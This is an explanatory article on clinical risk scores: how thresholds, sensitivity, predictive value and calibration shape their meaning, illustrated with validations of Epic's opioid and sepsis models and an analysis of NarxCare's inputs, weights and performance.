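# The authority of automated risk scores in clinical decisions, and how they can be contested

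## What a clinical risk score is and what it means to defer to one

A clinical risk score is a number or category, computed from a patient's data, that estimates the chance that the patient has an undetected condition or will develop one. Hospital staff use such scores to look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it is obvious at the bedside. Family doctors use them to decide whom to offer a statin. In the United States, prescribers and pharmacists see risk scores for opioid misuse, often through NarxCare. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) describes NarxCare as a proprietary system embedded in prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), the state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions. Some scores are sums that a nurse can do on paper. Software calculates many newer ones from the electronic health record and displays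 them whether or not anyone asked.

An automated risk score can lead a clinician to act against their own impression, and a patient can be denied a treatment because of it. Often neither of them can see how the software calculated the score. How much weight it deserves is partly a statistical question and partly a question of how people use it, and the two are easy to confuse.

### From a record to an action

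QRISK3 is a British score that estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) describes how it combines 21 predictors into a percentage, then presents the same risk as the number of people out of a hundred with the same risk factors who are likely to have either event in that time.

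A clinical risk score is produced by a model, a formula whose weights the developers fitted to the records of past patients. In logistic regression, the most common method among the 130 deployed systems that Gray and colleagues reviewed, the formula multiplies each predictor by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The developers choose the weights that best reproduce a recorded outcome, called the label. If the records don't contain what they want to predict, they use a proxy, such as the number of prescribers a patient has seen in place of drug misuse.

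To decide what to do with a percentage, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a patient counts as high risk, and attach an action to it, such as a prescription or a further test. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) argue in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that the threshold is not part of the model. In 2013 two American cardiology bodies lowered the accepted threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force later raised it. A patient whose risk lay between the two thresholds could move in and out of the high-risk group with no change in their health or medical record.

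Where the line should fall depends on what happens to the people on either side of it. Wynants and colleagues work this through for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of a needless operation at 5, the percentage of such patients who suffer a serious complication. They put the benefit of catching a real cancer at 80, because they estimate that 95% of patients with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, against 15% of those whose cancer doctors find. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that does least harm overall is then

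harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + benefit of a true one) = 5 ÷ (5 + 80) ≈ 6%.

A surgeon who accepts those values should treat a 7% chance of cancer as reason enough to operate, although the tumour is probably benign.

Developers rarely show reasoning of that kind. About half of the systems in Gray and colleagues' review sort patients into classes, but only 35 of the papers behind them state the sorting rule. Seventeen of those 35 use an arbitrary cut-off, and eleven use the one that optimises some statistic. Even a statistical optimum involves a value judgment, because the threshold that minimises the number of errors is the right one only if a missed cancer is exactly as bad as a needless operation. Sorting also discards information. At a cut-off of 41%, one of several that Wynants and colleagues consider, a woman with a 30% chance of cancer is labelled "low risk".

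### One opioid score and 704,764 patients

Epic, the American health records company behind the MyChart patient portal, developed its Opioid Risk Score in 2019. In *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested the score on patients whose data Epic had not used to build it, which is what "external validation" means. They took 704,764 primary care patients aged 18 to 75 with no diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start, and checked who received that diagnosis or had an opioid overdose in the next twelve months. The patients attended 92 clinics in Pennsylvania, in Minneapolis and along the border of Minnesota and North Dakota, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, which draws on an interview with Hooker.

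| | Diagnosis or overdose within 12 months | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

(The study's abstract gives 702,406 patients without the outcome, four more than the cohort has room for.)

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags, which here is 185 of 2,362, or 7.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which here is 185 of 2,665, or 6.9%. The two figures are close in this case, but they matter to different people. Someone planning overdose prevention for a region needs the sensitivity, which means that the score misses more than nine in ten cases. A flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, which means that about thirteen of every fourteen flagged people had neither an overdose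 nor a diagnosis that year.

These terms are easily confused. Anson's article on Pain News Network, *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, gives a "false positive rate" of 92.2% for the high-risk group, but that figure is the share of cases that the score missed. The share of flags that were false is 93.1%, and the false positive rate in the statistical sense, the share of people without the outcome whom the score flagged, is 0.35%. Accuracy, by contrast, makes the score look better than it is. The score classified 99.3% of patients correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 99.7%.

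Hooker and colleagues nevertheless call the score's discrimination excellent. Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to have the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Epic's score reached 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect ranking.

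A score can rank that well and still miss 92% of cases because the c-statistic covers every possible threshold, while the flag uses a single, very high one that only 0.38% of patients exceeded. Many of the people who later overdosed or received a diagnosis probably scored above the average patient but well below that threshold. Lowering it would catch more of them but also produce more false positives. If the flag covered the top tenth of patients, some 70,000 people, the positive predictive value would be only 3.4% even if all 2,362 cases were among them. When an outcome is this rare, a score has to rank patients far better than most scores do for its flags to be usually right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, accordingly hold that no value of the AUROC is enough to make a model "useful".

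Calibration, a separate property, is how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur. In a well-calibrated model, about seven of every hundred patients with a predicted risk of 7% have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX to show how poorly calibrated a model can be while still ranking patients well. Dividing every probability from the model by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer now appears to have a risk below 1%. Hooker and colleagues found that Epic's score was poorly calibrated, with predicted risks too low for the patients who went on to have the outcome. Among flagged patients, however, the score seems to have overestimated risk. Filter reports that its designers expected about one flagged patient in ten to have the outcome, and the study found one in fourteen.

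The flag is still informative. In the whole cohort 0.34% of patients had the outcome, while among flagged patients 6.9% did, a rate more than 20 times as high. But if "high risk" means that the event will happen, the flag is usually wrong. The absence of a flag is much less informative, since it lowers the risk only from 0.34% to 0.31%. These figures support a warning from Lynn Webster, a pain specialist whom Anson quotes, that the score can falsely reassure clinicians about the large group labeled "low risk".

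These counts depend on how accurately the label captures opioid problems. Hooker told Filter that Epic's model combines overdose and diagnosis into one outcome, so it leaves out everyone who already has opioid use disorder and cannot predict their overdoses. The label also misses any diagnosis that nobody writes down. Psychiatric News' *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (2026) describes a survey of 1,470 primary care clinicians, which found that they do not always document the misuse they recognise. Some of the 2,480 false flags may therefore belong to people whose opioid problems were never recorded, but we cannot tell how many from the validation.

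Whether a flag with these properties is worth having depends on what clinicians do in response. There were 13.4 false flags for every true one, so acting on the flag does more good than harm only if the benefit of reaching one real case is more than 13.4 times the harm to a person flagged in error. Offering naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, could well pass that test, because a person who never needs it loses little. Withholding pain treatment in response to the same flag would do much more harm to a person flagged in error, so its benefit to each real case would have to be much larger.

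### Taking a score's word

Clinicians used risk scores to refuse treatment before machine learning was involved. More than twenty years ago Webster developed the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire that took less than a minute to administer and score. Reporting sexual abuse before adolescence added 3 points to a woman's score and none to a man's. Webster meant the total to guide how closely a doctor should monitor a patient on opioids. In columns on the site that carries Anson's report, he has since described doctors who used the answers to deny patients opioids altogether, particularly women. In 2019 Martin Cheatle's team published a version without the abuse question that was at least as accurate. Anyone could see how many points each answer earned, so opacity cannot fully explain why people treat a score as a decision.

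The tool had acquired epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose word people take as a reason to believe something, sometimes in place of their own judgment. Some philosophers use a stricter standard. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition on which an authority must actually be better placed than the person relying on it, in a given domain and for a given purpose. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that systems which deliver correlations without causes are tools and cannot be medical authorities. In the looser, everyday sense, a score can have authority without deserving it. Webster makes this complaint about both Epic and NarxCare, saying that a proprietary label can take on "a false authority" once it is in the chart.

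A doctor can defer to a risk score to different degrees. Suppose she opens the record of a patient with chronic pain and finds Epic's flag. She may treat it as one piece of evidence among others. She then raises her estimate of the risk from a fraction of a percent to about 7%, and adjusts it again for what she knows of the patient, such as ten years on a steady dose without trouble. She may instead follow the flag unless she has a reason not to. Lange lists reasons that should count: the case lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring error, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something that the system plausibly did not take into account. Finally, she may treat the flag as a verdict that replaces her own judgment.

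Lange rejects treating an AI system's output as a verdict, but defends treating it as evidence or as a default, and uses a single name for both. A clinician who treats the output as evidence needs a reason each time to give it weight, while one who treats it as a default follows it unless there is a reason not to. In a short appointment, with no time to look for such a reason, a default may be hard to tell from a verdict.

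It also matters what the doctor defers to. If she defers entirely to the measured rate, she will believe that this patient has roughly a 7% chance of the outcome and will most likely be fine. If she defers to the category, she will believe that the patient is "high risk", with no figure attached, and perhaps also that the patient is misusing drugs, which the model gives her no reason to believe. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) argue in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that published performance across a population never by itself warrants relying on the output for an individual. That seems too strong for a well-calibrated probability, which is a sensible starting estimate when the doctor knows little else about the patient. Their argument is more convincing when the output is only a category.

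### Overriding a score and challenging it

Two physicians who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and perhaps find the mistake. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, reports the worry that an algorithm cannot provide this kind of explanation, which leaves it unclear how much weight to give its suggestion. A clinician who disagrees with a score can override it, meaning decide to act against it. For example, a doctor who thinks a flag is mistaken for a particular patient can prescribe anyway.

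A patient who disagrees with a score cannot override it by prescribing something else, but can challenge it by disputing the data, the score or the resulting decision and asking someone else to change it. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a score and have it corrected or set aside. A system can let clinicians override scores easily while giving patients almost no ability to contest them.

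Overriding a score also corrects only one decision. Hanhart and Zohar point out that diagnostic models of the kind they study stay fixed once regulators have cleared them and do not learn from clinicians who overrule them. An override has no effect on the system or the institution unless someone has set up a way to report it. Epic's flag could still be in the chart when the patient sees the next prescriber, who may be less inclined to doubt it. A successful challenge to the score itself could remove the flag for every later reader, but the patient first has to know that the score exists.

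What a challenger needs to show depends on where the fault lies. If the record includes another person's prescriptions, the data are wrong, and correcting them may change the score. If somebody set the threshold without considering the harm of a false flag, the score may be sound, and the complaint belongs with the vendor or the health system. A patient who accepts both the score and the threshold can still object to losing pain treatment over them, and that dispute is with the clinician. A year without the predicted event is almost no evidence that a patient's score was wrong, because a 7% risk means that about 93 in every hundred such patients will not have the event. Epic's score flagged 2,480 people who then had neither an overdose nor a diagnosis, and any of them could truthfully call the flag a false alarm without showing that their score was wrong.

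## How prescription records become an opioid risk score

NarxCare uses a much narrower record than a hospital chart. When a pharmacy dispenses an opioid, a sedative, a stimulant or another controlled drug, it reports the drug, the dose, the prescriber and the patient to the state's prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). NarxCare calculates four scores from these reports. Three are Narx Scores, one each for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants, and the fourth is the Overdose Risk Score. Bamboo Health, the manufacturer, explains most of the arithmetic in its *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) for clinicians.

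A PDMP entry records that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not whether the patient took it or why the doctor prescribed it. Anything NarxCare reports is therefore only indirect evidence of misuse.

### The three Narx Scores

The software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies and days of overlapping prescriptions, and adds up the doses. To compare different drugs, it converts opioid doses into morphine milligram equivalents, a common scale of strength, and sedative doses into lorazepam equivalents. It repeats each count for the past two months, six months, one year and two years.

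A reference table then converts each count into a value from 0 to 99, which roughly ranks the patient against everyone else in the state's PDMP. In the company's example table, one prescriber in two months converts to 19, four to 64 and six to 85. Six prescribers over two years convert to only 30, because recent prescriptions count for more.

Finally the software averages the four periods and combines the factors. For the narcotic score, opioid dose has a weight of 3, overlaps 2, and sedative dose, prescribers and pharmacies 1 each. Bamboo Health works through a hypothetical patient with 15 prescribers and six pharmacies in two years, whose averages are 84 for opioid dose, 57 for overlaps, 0 for sedatives, 77 for prescribers and 61 for pharmacies:

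(3 × 84 + 2 × 57 + 0 + 77 + 61) ÷ 8 = 504 ÷ 8 = 63.

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software puts a 2 on the end and displays 632. Because the last digit is a separate count of these prescriptions, a rise from 632 to 633 means only that the patient has one more.

The developers chose the weights, making dose half the score, rather than fitting them to outcomes such as overdoses or diagnoses. A Narx Score therefore measures how unusual a prescription history is, which does not establish that the history is dangerous. The scale is also easy to misread. In the state whose data the company reports, only about 1% of patients scored 600 or more, though a score of 632 looks only somewhat above the middle.

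Nearly 300 of those 632 points come from who wrote and filled the prescriptions. If the same patient had received the same opioids at the same doses from one prescriber and one pharmacy, the score would be about 350. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), overlaps count only between prescriptions from different prescribers, so the overlap factor would drop to zero. On the example tables, the prescriber factor would average 11 and the pharmacy factor 16.

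Those points are meant to detect "doctor shopping", or collecting prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about one another. A cancer patient whose surgeon, oncologist and palliative care doctor each prescribe an opioid gets them too. Bamboo Health gives the example of a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotic score of 671. The company points out that his clinic may rotate its staff, or that he may have to rely on urgent care. The score would be the same either way, and the company tells clinicians to read the underlying prescriptions to find out which explanation applies.

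Another of its examples is a woman with anxiety who takes benzodiazepines, a class of sedative. Her PDMP record contains no opioids, yet her narcotic score is 30. Bamboo Health deliberately adds this "awareness value" because opioids and sedatives are dangerous together. A clinician who took the score as evidence of past opioid use would be wrong.

### The Overdose Risk Score

The fourth number was fitted to a recorded outcome, overdose death. The developers identified more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state whose deaths between 2013 and 2016 were ruled unintentional overdoses after autopsy. They matched these people by age and gender to about 500,000 others who received controlled drugs in the same years and did not die of an overdose, then fitted a logistic regression using nine PDMP measures. Total opioid dose in the past year had the largest weight, 25–30%.

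An autopsy finding is a more reliable label than a recorded diagnosis. But Bamboo Health acknowledges that illicit opioids, which PDMPs do not record, became a much larger cause of overdose death after the training period. The original model also counted buprenorphine and other medication for opioid addiction as part of a patient's opioid dose, so starting treatment could raise the score.

The revised model in the 2024 manual has ten inputs. A history of medication for opioid addiction is now a separate input and has the largest weight, 30%. Prescriptions that the company classes as high-risk account for 19%, being male for 16%, the number of pharmacies for 10% and age for up to 6%. Long-term opioid use has a weight below 1% and lowers the score.

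The score uses addiction medication as an uneven proxy for addiction. The study cited in the manual for this input is about overdoses after people *stop* long-term buprenorphine, but the input covers any history of treatment. Wang and colleagues also note that specialised methadone clinics may not report to PDMPs because of federal confidentiality rules. Two people with the same history of addiction could therefore get different scores depending on where they were treated.

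The manual includes two examples of how age and sex affect the score. A 56-year-old man whose only controlled-drug prescription in the past year was for testosterone scores 320. A 33-year-old man with four benzodiazepine prescriptions in two years scores 380. Bamboo Health attributes the first score entirely to age and sex, and the second to age, sex and the use of two pharmacies. Men die of overdoses more often than women, so giving weight to sex is statistically defensible. But the score appears under the heading "Overdose Risk Score" in a report on the patient's prescriptions, and a pharmacist could easily think that 320 reflects the first man's drug use. The model also has no data on previous overdoses, mental illness or lung disease, which the company lists as possible influences on the risk of death.

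### What the clinician sees

Bamboo Health intends Narx Scores to appear automatically and encourages clinicians to look at them early in a visit. Many health systems put the scores in the header of the patient's record or beside the vital signs, height and weight. The company compares them to blood pressure, in that no single value is normal for everyone. The comparison is limited because a Narx Score ranks pharmacy transactions and, unlike blood pressure, doesn't measure the patient's body.

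This display can hide missing data. If the software lacks data it needs, it shows 000, which is also the score of a teenager who has never had a controlled drug.

The company publishes no score above which a clinician should refuse a prescription, but other thresholds determine the labels and warnings that clinicians see. The revised overdose score is labelled "below average", "average" or "above average", with cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles among some three million patients in a Mid-Atlantic state. About a quarter of those patients would therefore be "above average" however safe they all were. State officials can add warnings with their own thresholds, such as for daily dose or number of prescribers.

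Clinicians can also make up their own cutoff for the score. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that Elizabeth Amirault was in severe pain at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in August 2022 while waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of the score. Bamboo Health warns throughout its manuals that nothing in NarxCare should be the sole justification for giving or withholding a drug. If her account is right, the nurse practitioner used the score as his sole justification for refusing her narcotics.

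### The dispute over inputs

In *Dosing Discrimination*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva (2022) lists many more data sources for NarxCare, including health records, court records, and histories of crime and sexual trauma. She writes that its risk indicators include how far patients travel and how they pay. She expects such proxies to inflate the scores of women, racial minorities, and poor, uninsured or rural patients.

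In its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, Bamboo Health denies that NarxCare or any part of it has ever contained criminal history, medical claims, sexual assault history or data from electronic health records. The company says its analytics also exclude race, ethnicity, insurance status and payment method.

The published lists of inputs for the current product support the company, since every item is a count, a dose or a demographic detail that a PDMP holds. But the lists appeared after Oliva's article, and outsiders cannot check them against the software. Her suspicion had some basis, because state user manuals as late as May 2020 described plans to add data from outside the PDMP.

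The two sides may partly be describing different things. States can display other information on the same screen as the scores, such as marijuana registration cards or past use of naloxone, and Bamboo Health (2025) announced that Ohio would add alerts for previous overdoses. According to the company's 2023 overview, these additions don't change the scores. A clinician who sees them all together may not realize this.

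Much of Oliva's argument holds even if the company is right about every input. Someone without a regular doctor, who depends on urgent care and fills prescriptions wherever the drug is in stock, will end up with more prescribers and pharmacies on record. Poverty can therefore raise that person's score even though the formula does not include income, race or insurance. Her prediction about women is less likely to hold for the revised overdose score, which is higher for men, other things being equal.

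### A simple model with unpublished numbers

Both calculations are simple by the standards of machine learning. A Narx Score is a weighted average, and the Overdose Risk Score comes from a logistic regression whose weights change when the company fits a new version. According to the company, neither learns from the patients it scores. Arguments that treat NarxCare as a self-learning system too complex to follow therefore do not fit it.

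The score is opaque mainly for commercial reasons. Bamboo Health declined to give KFF Health News the formula in 2023. The company now says it shares inputs and weighting with its clients, and anyone can find the manuals online. But the manuals give the overdose model's weights only as percentages, without the coefficients needed to recompute a patient's score, and they include only parts of the tables behind the Narx Scores.

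The 16% weight for being male is unexpected because, according to the manual, the developers matched the people who died to the comparison group by age and gender. Such matching normally removes any difference in age or gender that a model could use. There may be a good explanation, such as a later adjustment from national death rates, but a reader would need the full specification to find it. Bamboo Health could provide that in a few pages, whereas the developer of a large neural network could not.

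### How well the scores perform

In a leaflet from Bamboo Health (2022), Gerald Cochran of the University of Utah describes a study he led as the first external evaluation of Narx Scores. His team recruited patients at 19 pharmacies of one chain in Ohio and Indiana, and compared their narcotic scores with their answers to the ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. In *CTN-0138*, the protocol for a follow-up trial, Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2024) report an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which they call fair validity.

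The study also reported 17% false positives and 13% false negatives. These are probably percentages of all patients. If so, the score and the questionnaire gave the same result for 70% of patients, and a kappa of 0.35 implies that they would have done so for about 54% by chance. False positives were most common among people with worse pain and among those who were retired, disabled, widowed or on leave. Some of these people may have been misusing opioids and denied it on the questionnaire, but the same pattern would appear if heavy medical need raised the scores of people who weren't misusing them.

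Cochran's team did not follow anyone in that study to see who overdosed. Bamboo Health's president said in a press release that the study confirmed NarxCare's ability to help clinicians assess the risk of unintentional overdose death, but the team had tested a different score against a different outcome. Their follow-up trial, planned for 80 Ohio pharmacies, is more cautious. When a score is moderate or high, the pharmacist first asks the patient the ASSIST's questions about prescription opioids. If the patient turns out to be at low risk, the pharmacist asks about pain instead.

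For the Overdose Risk Score, Bamboo Health reports a positive predictive value of 75%, which it also calls precision. Taken literally, three of every four flagged patients would die of an overdose. The company's other figures show where the number comes from. The original model had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 81%, specificity being the share of people without the outcome whom a score leaves unflagged. If half the people in a test sample have died, the positive predictive value is

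0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.19) = 75%.

About one person in a hundred in the development data had died of an overdose. At that rate, the same model would have a positive predictive value of 3%, and among ordinary patients the value would be lower. *Wisdom of the CROUD* describes a different model, for opioid use disorder, with the same specificity and a sensitivity of 51%. Its positive predictive value was 0.4% at the disorder's real rate of 0.15% in the model's population.

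Bamboo Health also tested the original model in a second state, on about 400 people who died between 2017 and 2023 and 32,000 who did not. The model flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of those who did not, barely better than flagging people at random. Very high scores were still somewhat informative, since people scoring 500 or more had about four times the odds of death of people scoring below 200.

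The company reports much better results for the revised model in the same kind of test, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73%. Its own counts are hard to reconcile with those results. Three quarters of the people who died scored 300 or more, but so did 64% of those who did not, a specificity of 36% at that threshold. The odds of death also rose little as scores increased above 200. Compared with people below 200, the odds were 3.8 times as high for scores of 200–299 and 4.8 times as high for scores of 500 or more. In the development data, people scoring 500–599 had 182 times the odds. The 4.8 is imprecise because the second state had only about 30 deaths in the top group, but even the upper end of its confidence interval is 8.7.

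### What the 2026 reconstruction shows

Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the original overdose model from the 2023 overview using 33.5 million observations from California's PDMP and 1.6 million from an insurance claims database. Neither source included overdose deaths, so they instead predicted who received medication for opioid addiction in the PDMP data and who was diagnosed with an opioid-related adverse event in the claims. They trained logistic regressions, neural networks and several other model types, some with added data on patients' neighbourhoods. Positive predictive values ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the company's 0.75. Wang and colleagues suggest that undisclosed inputs, undocumented processing or a flaw in how the company built its dataset could explain the gap.

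Most of it has a simpler explanation. The study's supplementary tables, *Comparison of NarxCare® Baseline Predictive Features with Reconstructed Feature Sets*, also give sensitivity and specificity, which do not depend directly on how common the outcome is. The last column below shows what each logistic regression would have scored on a half-and-half sample like the company's, calculated from those two measures.

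| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share with the outcome | Positive predictive value | The same if half had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo Health, original model | 57% | 81% | 50% (implied) | 75% | 75% |
| Rebuilt, California PDMP | 60% | 71% | 0.8% | 2% | 67% |
| Rebuilt, insurance claims | 55% | 75% | 10.4% | 20% | 69% |

Compared on equal terms, the rebuilt models perform somewhat worse than the company's, but the difference is small enough to explain without assuming that the company's model contains something undisclosed. The reconstruction shows that the published inputs produce mostly false flags when used to predict outcomes this rare. In the PDMP data, 98 in every 100 flags were false, and in the claims data, four in five were.

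The rebuilt models cannot show how often NarxCare itself is wrong, because they predict different outcomes in different populations with different weights, and they imitate a version that the company has since revised. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim that NarxCare's outputs are incorrect. Finding out how often they are would require testing the actual scores against later overdoses, preferably with separate results for different groups of patients. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found three public studies of NarxCare, all on small samples from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. None reported results by patient group, and nobody had measured whether using NarxCare prevents overdoses or changes what doctors prescribe.

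### How NarxCare spread

Published figures for how many states use NarxCare differ by a factor of two, mostly because they count different things. Bamboo Health says that more than 20 states use NarxCare, while more than 40 states and territories use its software to run their PDMPs, with or without the scores. McElfresh and colleagues, citing the company's website, report that 44 of 54 PDMPs use NarxCare, but that figure is probably for the larger group. Five of the six biggest pharmacy chains also use NarxCare. Many states require prescribers to check the PDMP, and opening NarxCare can satisfy that requirement.

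*The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, a study from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that drug companies helped to promote NarxCare. Its researchers searched an archive of more than three million opioid industry documents and found investments, educational campaigns and policy work that eased the tool's adoption. They argue that NarxCare suited the industry because it located the danger in individual patients and supported the message that opioids are effective if doctors prescribe them responsibly. Oliva instead emphasises law enforcement's role as a sponsor of PDMPs and their scoring software. Both accounts could be true, and an archive of industry documents will naturally show the industry's role most clearly. Neither account shows whether the scores are accurate.

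The company's description of the product has changed too. Bamboo Health (2021) promised "objective insight into potential drug misuse" in one product sheet and listed "predictive risk scores" in another from the same year. The company now says that the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether anyone will die of an overdose, and only shows how a patient resembles people who did. This is a fair warning against treating the score as a verdict, but it is less convincing as an account of the score's purpose, because the resemblance matters to a prescriber only if it is evidence about the patient's own risk.

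Other users still treat the score as a predictor, and not only of overdoses. At the Cleveland Clinic, Khan, Emara and colleagues (2026) studied 5,424 hip replacement patients in *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*. Patients who scored above 100 before surgery tended to improve less and to be less satisfied a year later. The 56-year-old man with one testosterone prescription would score well above 100.

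## When a score repeats what clinicians suspect or brings about what it predicts

A validation study compares a score with what later happened to patients, and usually assumes that the score did not influence the outcome. If surgeons saw the NarxCare scores of their hip replacement patients and gave less pain relief to those with high scores, the scores could have contributed to the poor recoveries that followed. The comparison can also mislead before anyone acts on a score. A model that predicts sepsis partly from the treatments doctors order may only reflect the doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

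### Suspicion in the record

Epic released its Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The original version is a logistic regression that produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes during a patient's stay. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Epic's own AUROC of 0.76–0.83 with the 0.63 that outside researchers found in 2021 across 38,455 hospitalisations. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the alert threshold in that study, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

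The model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect a serious infection, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treating sepsis. This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the outcome they are supposed to predict. In the more familiar form, developers accidentally include future data, such as a discharge code. Yang and colleagues point out that a check for future data would not catch an antibiotic order, because the order is already in the record when the software calculates the score.

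Clinicians' actions can help predict patients' outcomes accurately, even without test results. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using demographic details, admission data and the first day's charges, but no laboratory results or vital signs. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record.

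### The Michigan evaluation

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how early the Epic model could recognise sepsis, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that staff were considering sepsis.

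| Predictions counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those that also came before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The AUROC of 0.62 therefore includes many predictions made after staff had begun to act. Before any order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Its positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the rate of sepsis among all the patients, so staff could have done as well by picking patients at random.

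Some accounts give a different figure for the earliest period. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports 53%, which corresponds to the AUROC of 0.53 before the first blood culture, by which time a doctor might already have ordered antibiotics or a lactate test. Before any of the four orders, the model flagged one in five of the patients who developed sepsis, not the roughly half that 53% might suggest.

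The Epic model's AUROC may have fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay, and not only because the model relied on doctors' orders. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the Epic model's drop is probably due to the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, but its larger drop suggests that it also depended on clinicians' actions. Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not have been enough to make it an early warning.

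The same dependence can falsely reassure doctors. If a doctor has not thought of sepsis and has ordered no tests, some software treats the missing results as normal and shows a low score, which gives the doctor another reason not to test. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call this an "awareness deadlock" and consider such a system worse than none. They built an alternative that uses no test results, only nine facts that emergency departments record for nearly everyone on arrival, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. Its AUROC was 0.74–0.79 at four hospitals.

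### What the newer version can do

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. It performs much better than the first but has not fully replaced it. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026: *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

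Wong and colleagues tested the original and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

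The new version was already sending alerts during the study, which could have made it look more accurate. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a standard research definition that counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt clinicians to do both, especially where a protocol requires nurses to respond, so a patient with unexplained organ trouble can end up recorded as having sepsis. The researchers acknowledge this and note that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch. That is only partly reassuring, because the original version had also been sending alerts before it.

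Better evidence comes from hospitals that stored the new version's scores without showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found 0.86 in 31,951 hospitalisations at another group in the state. The effect of alerts on the records therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

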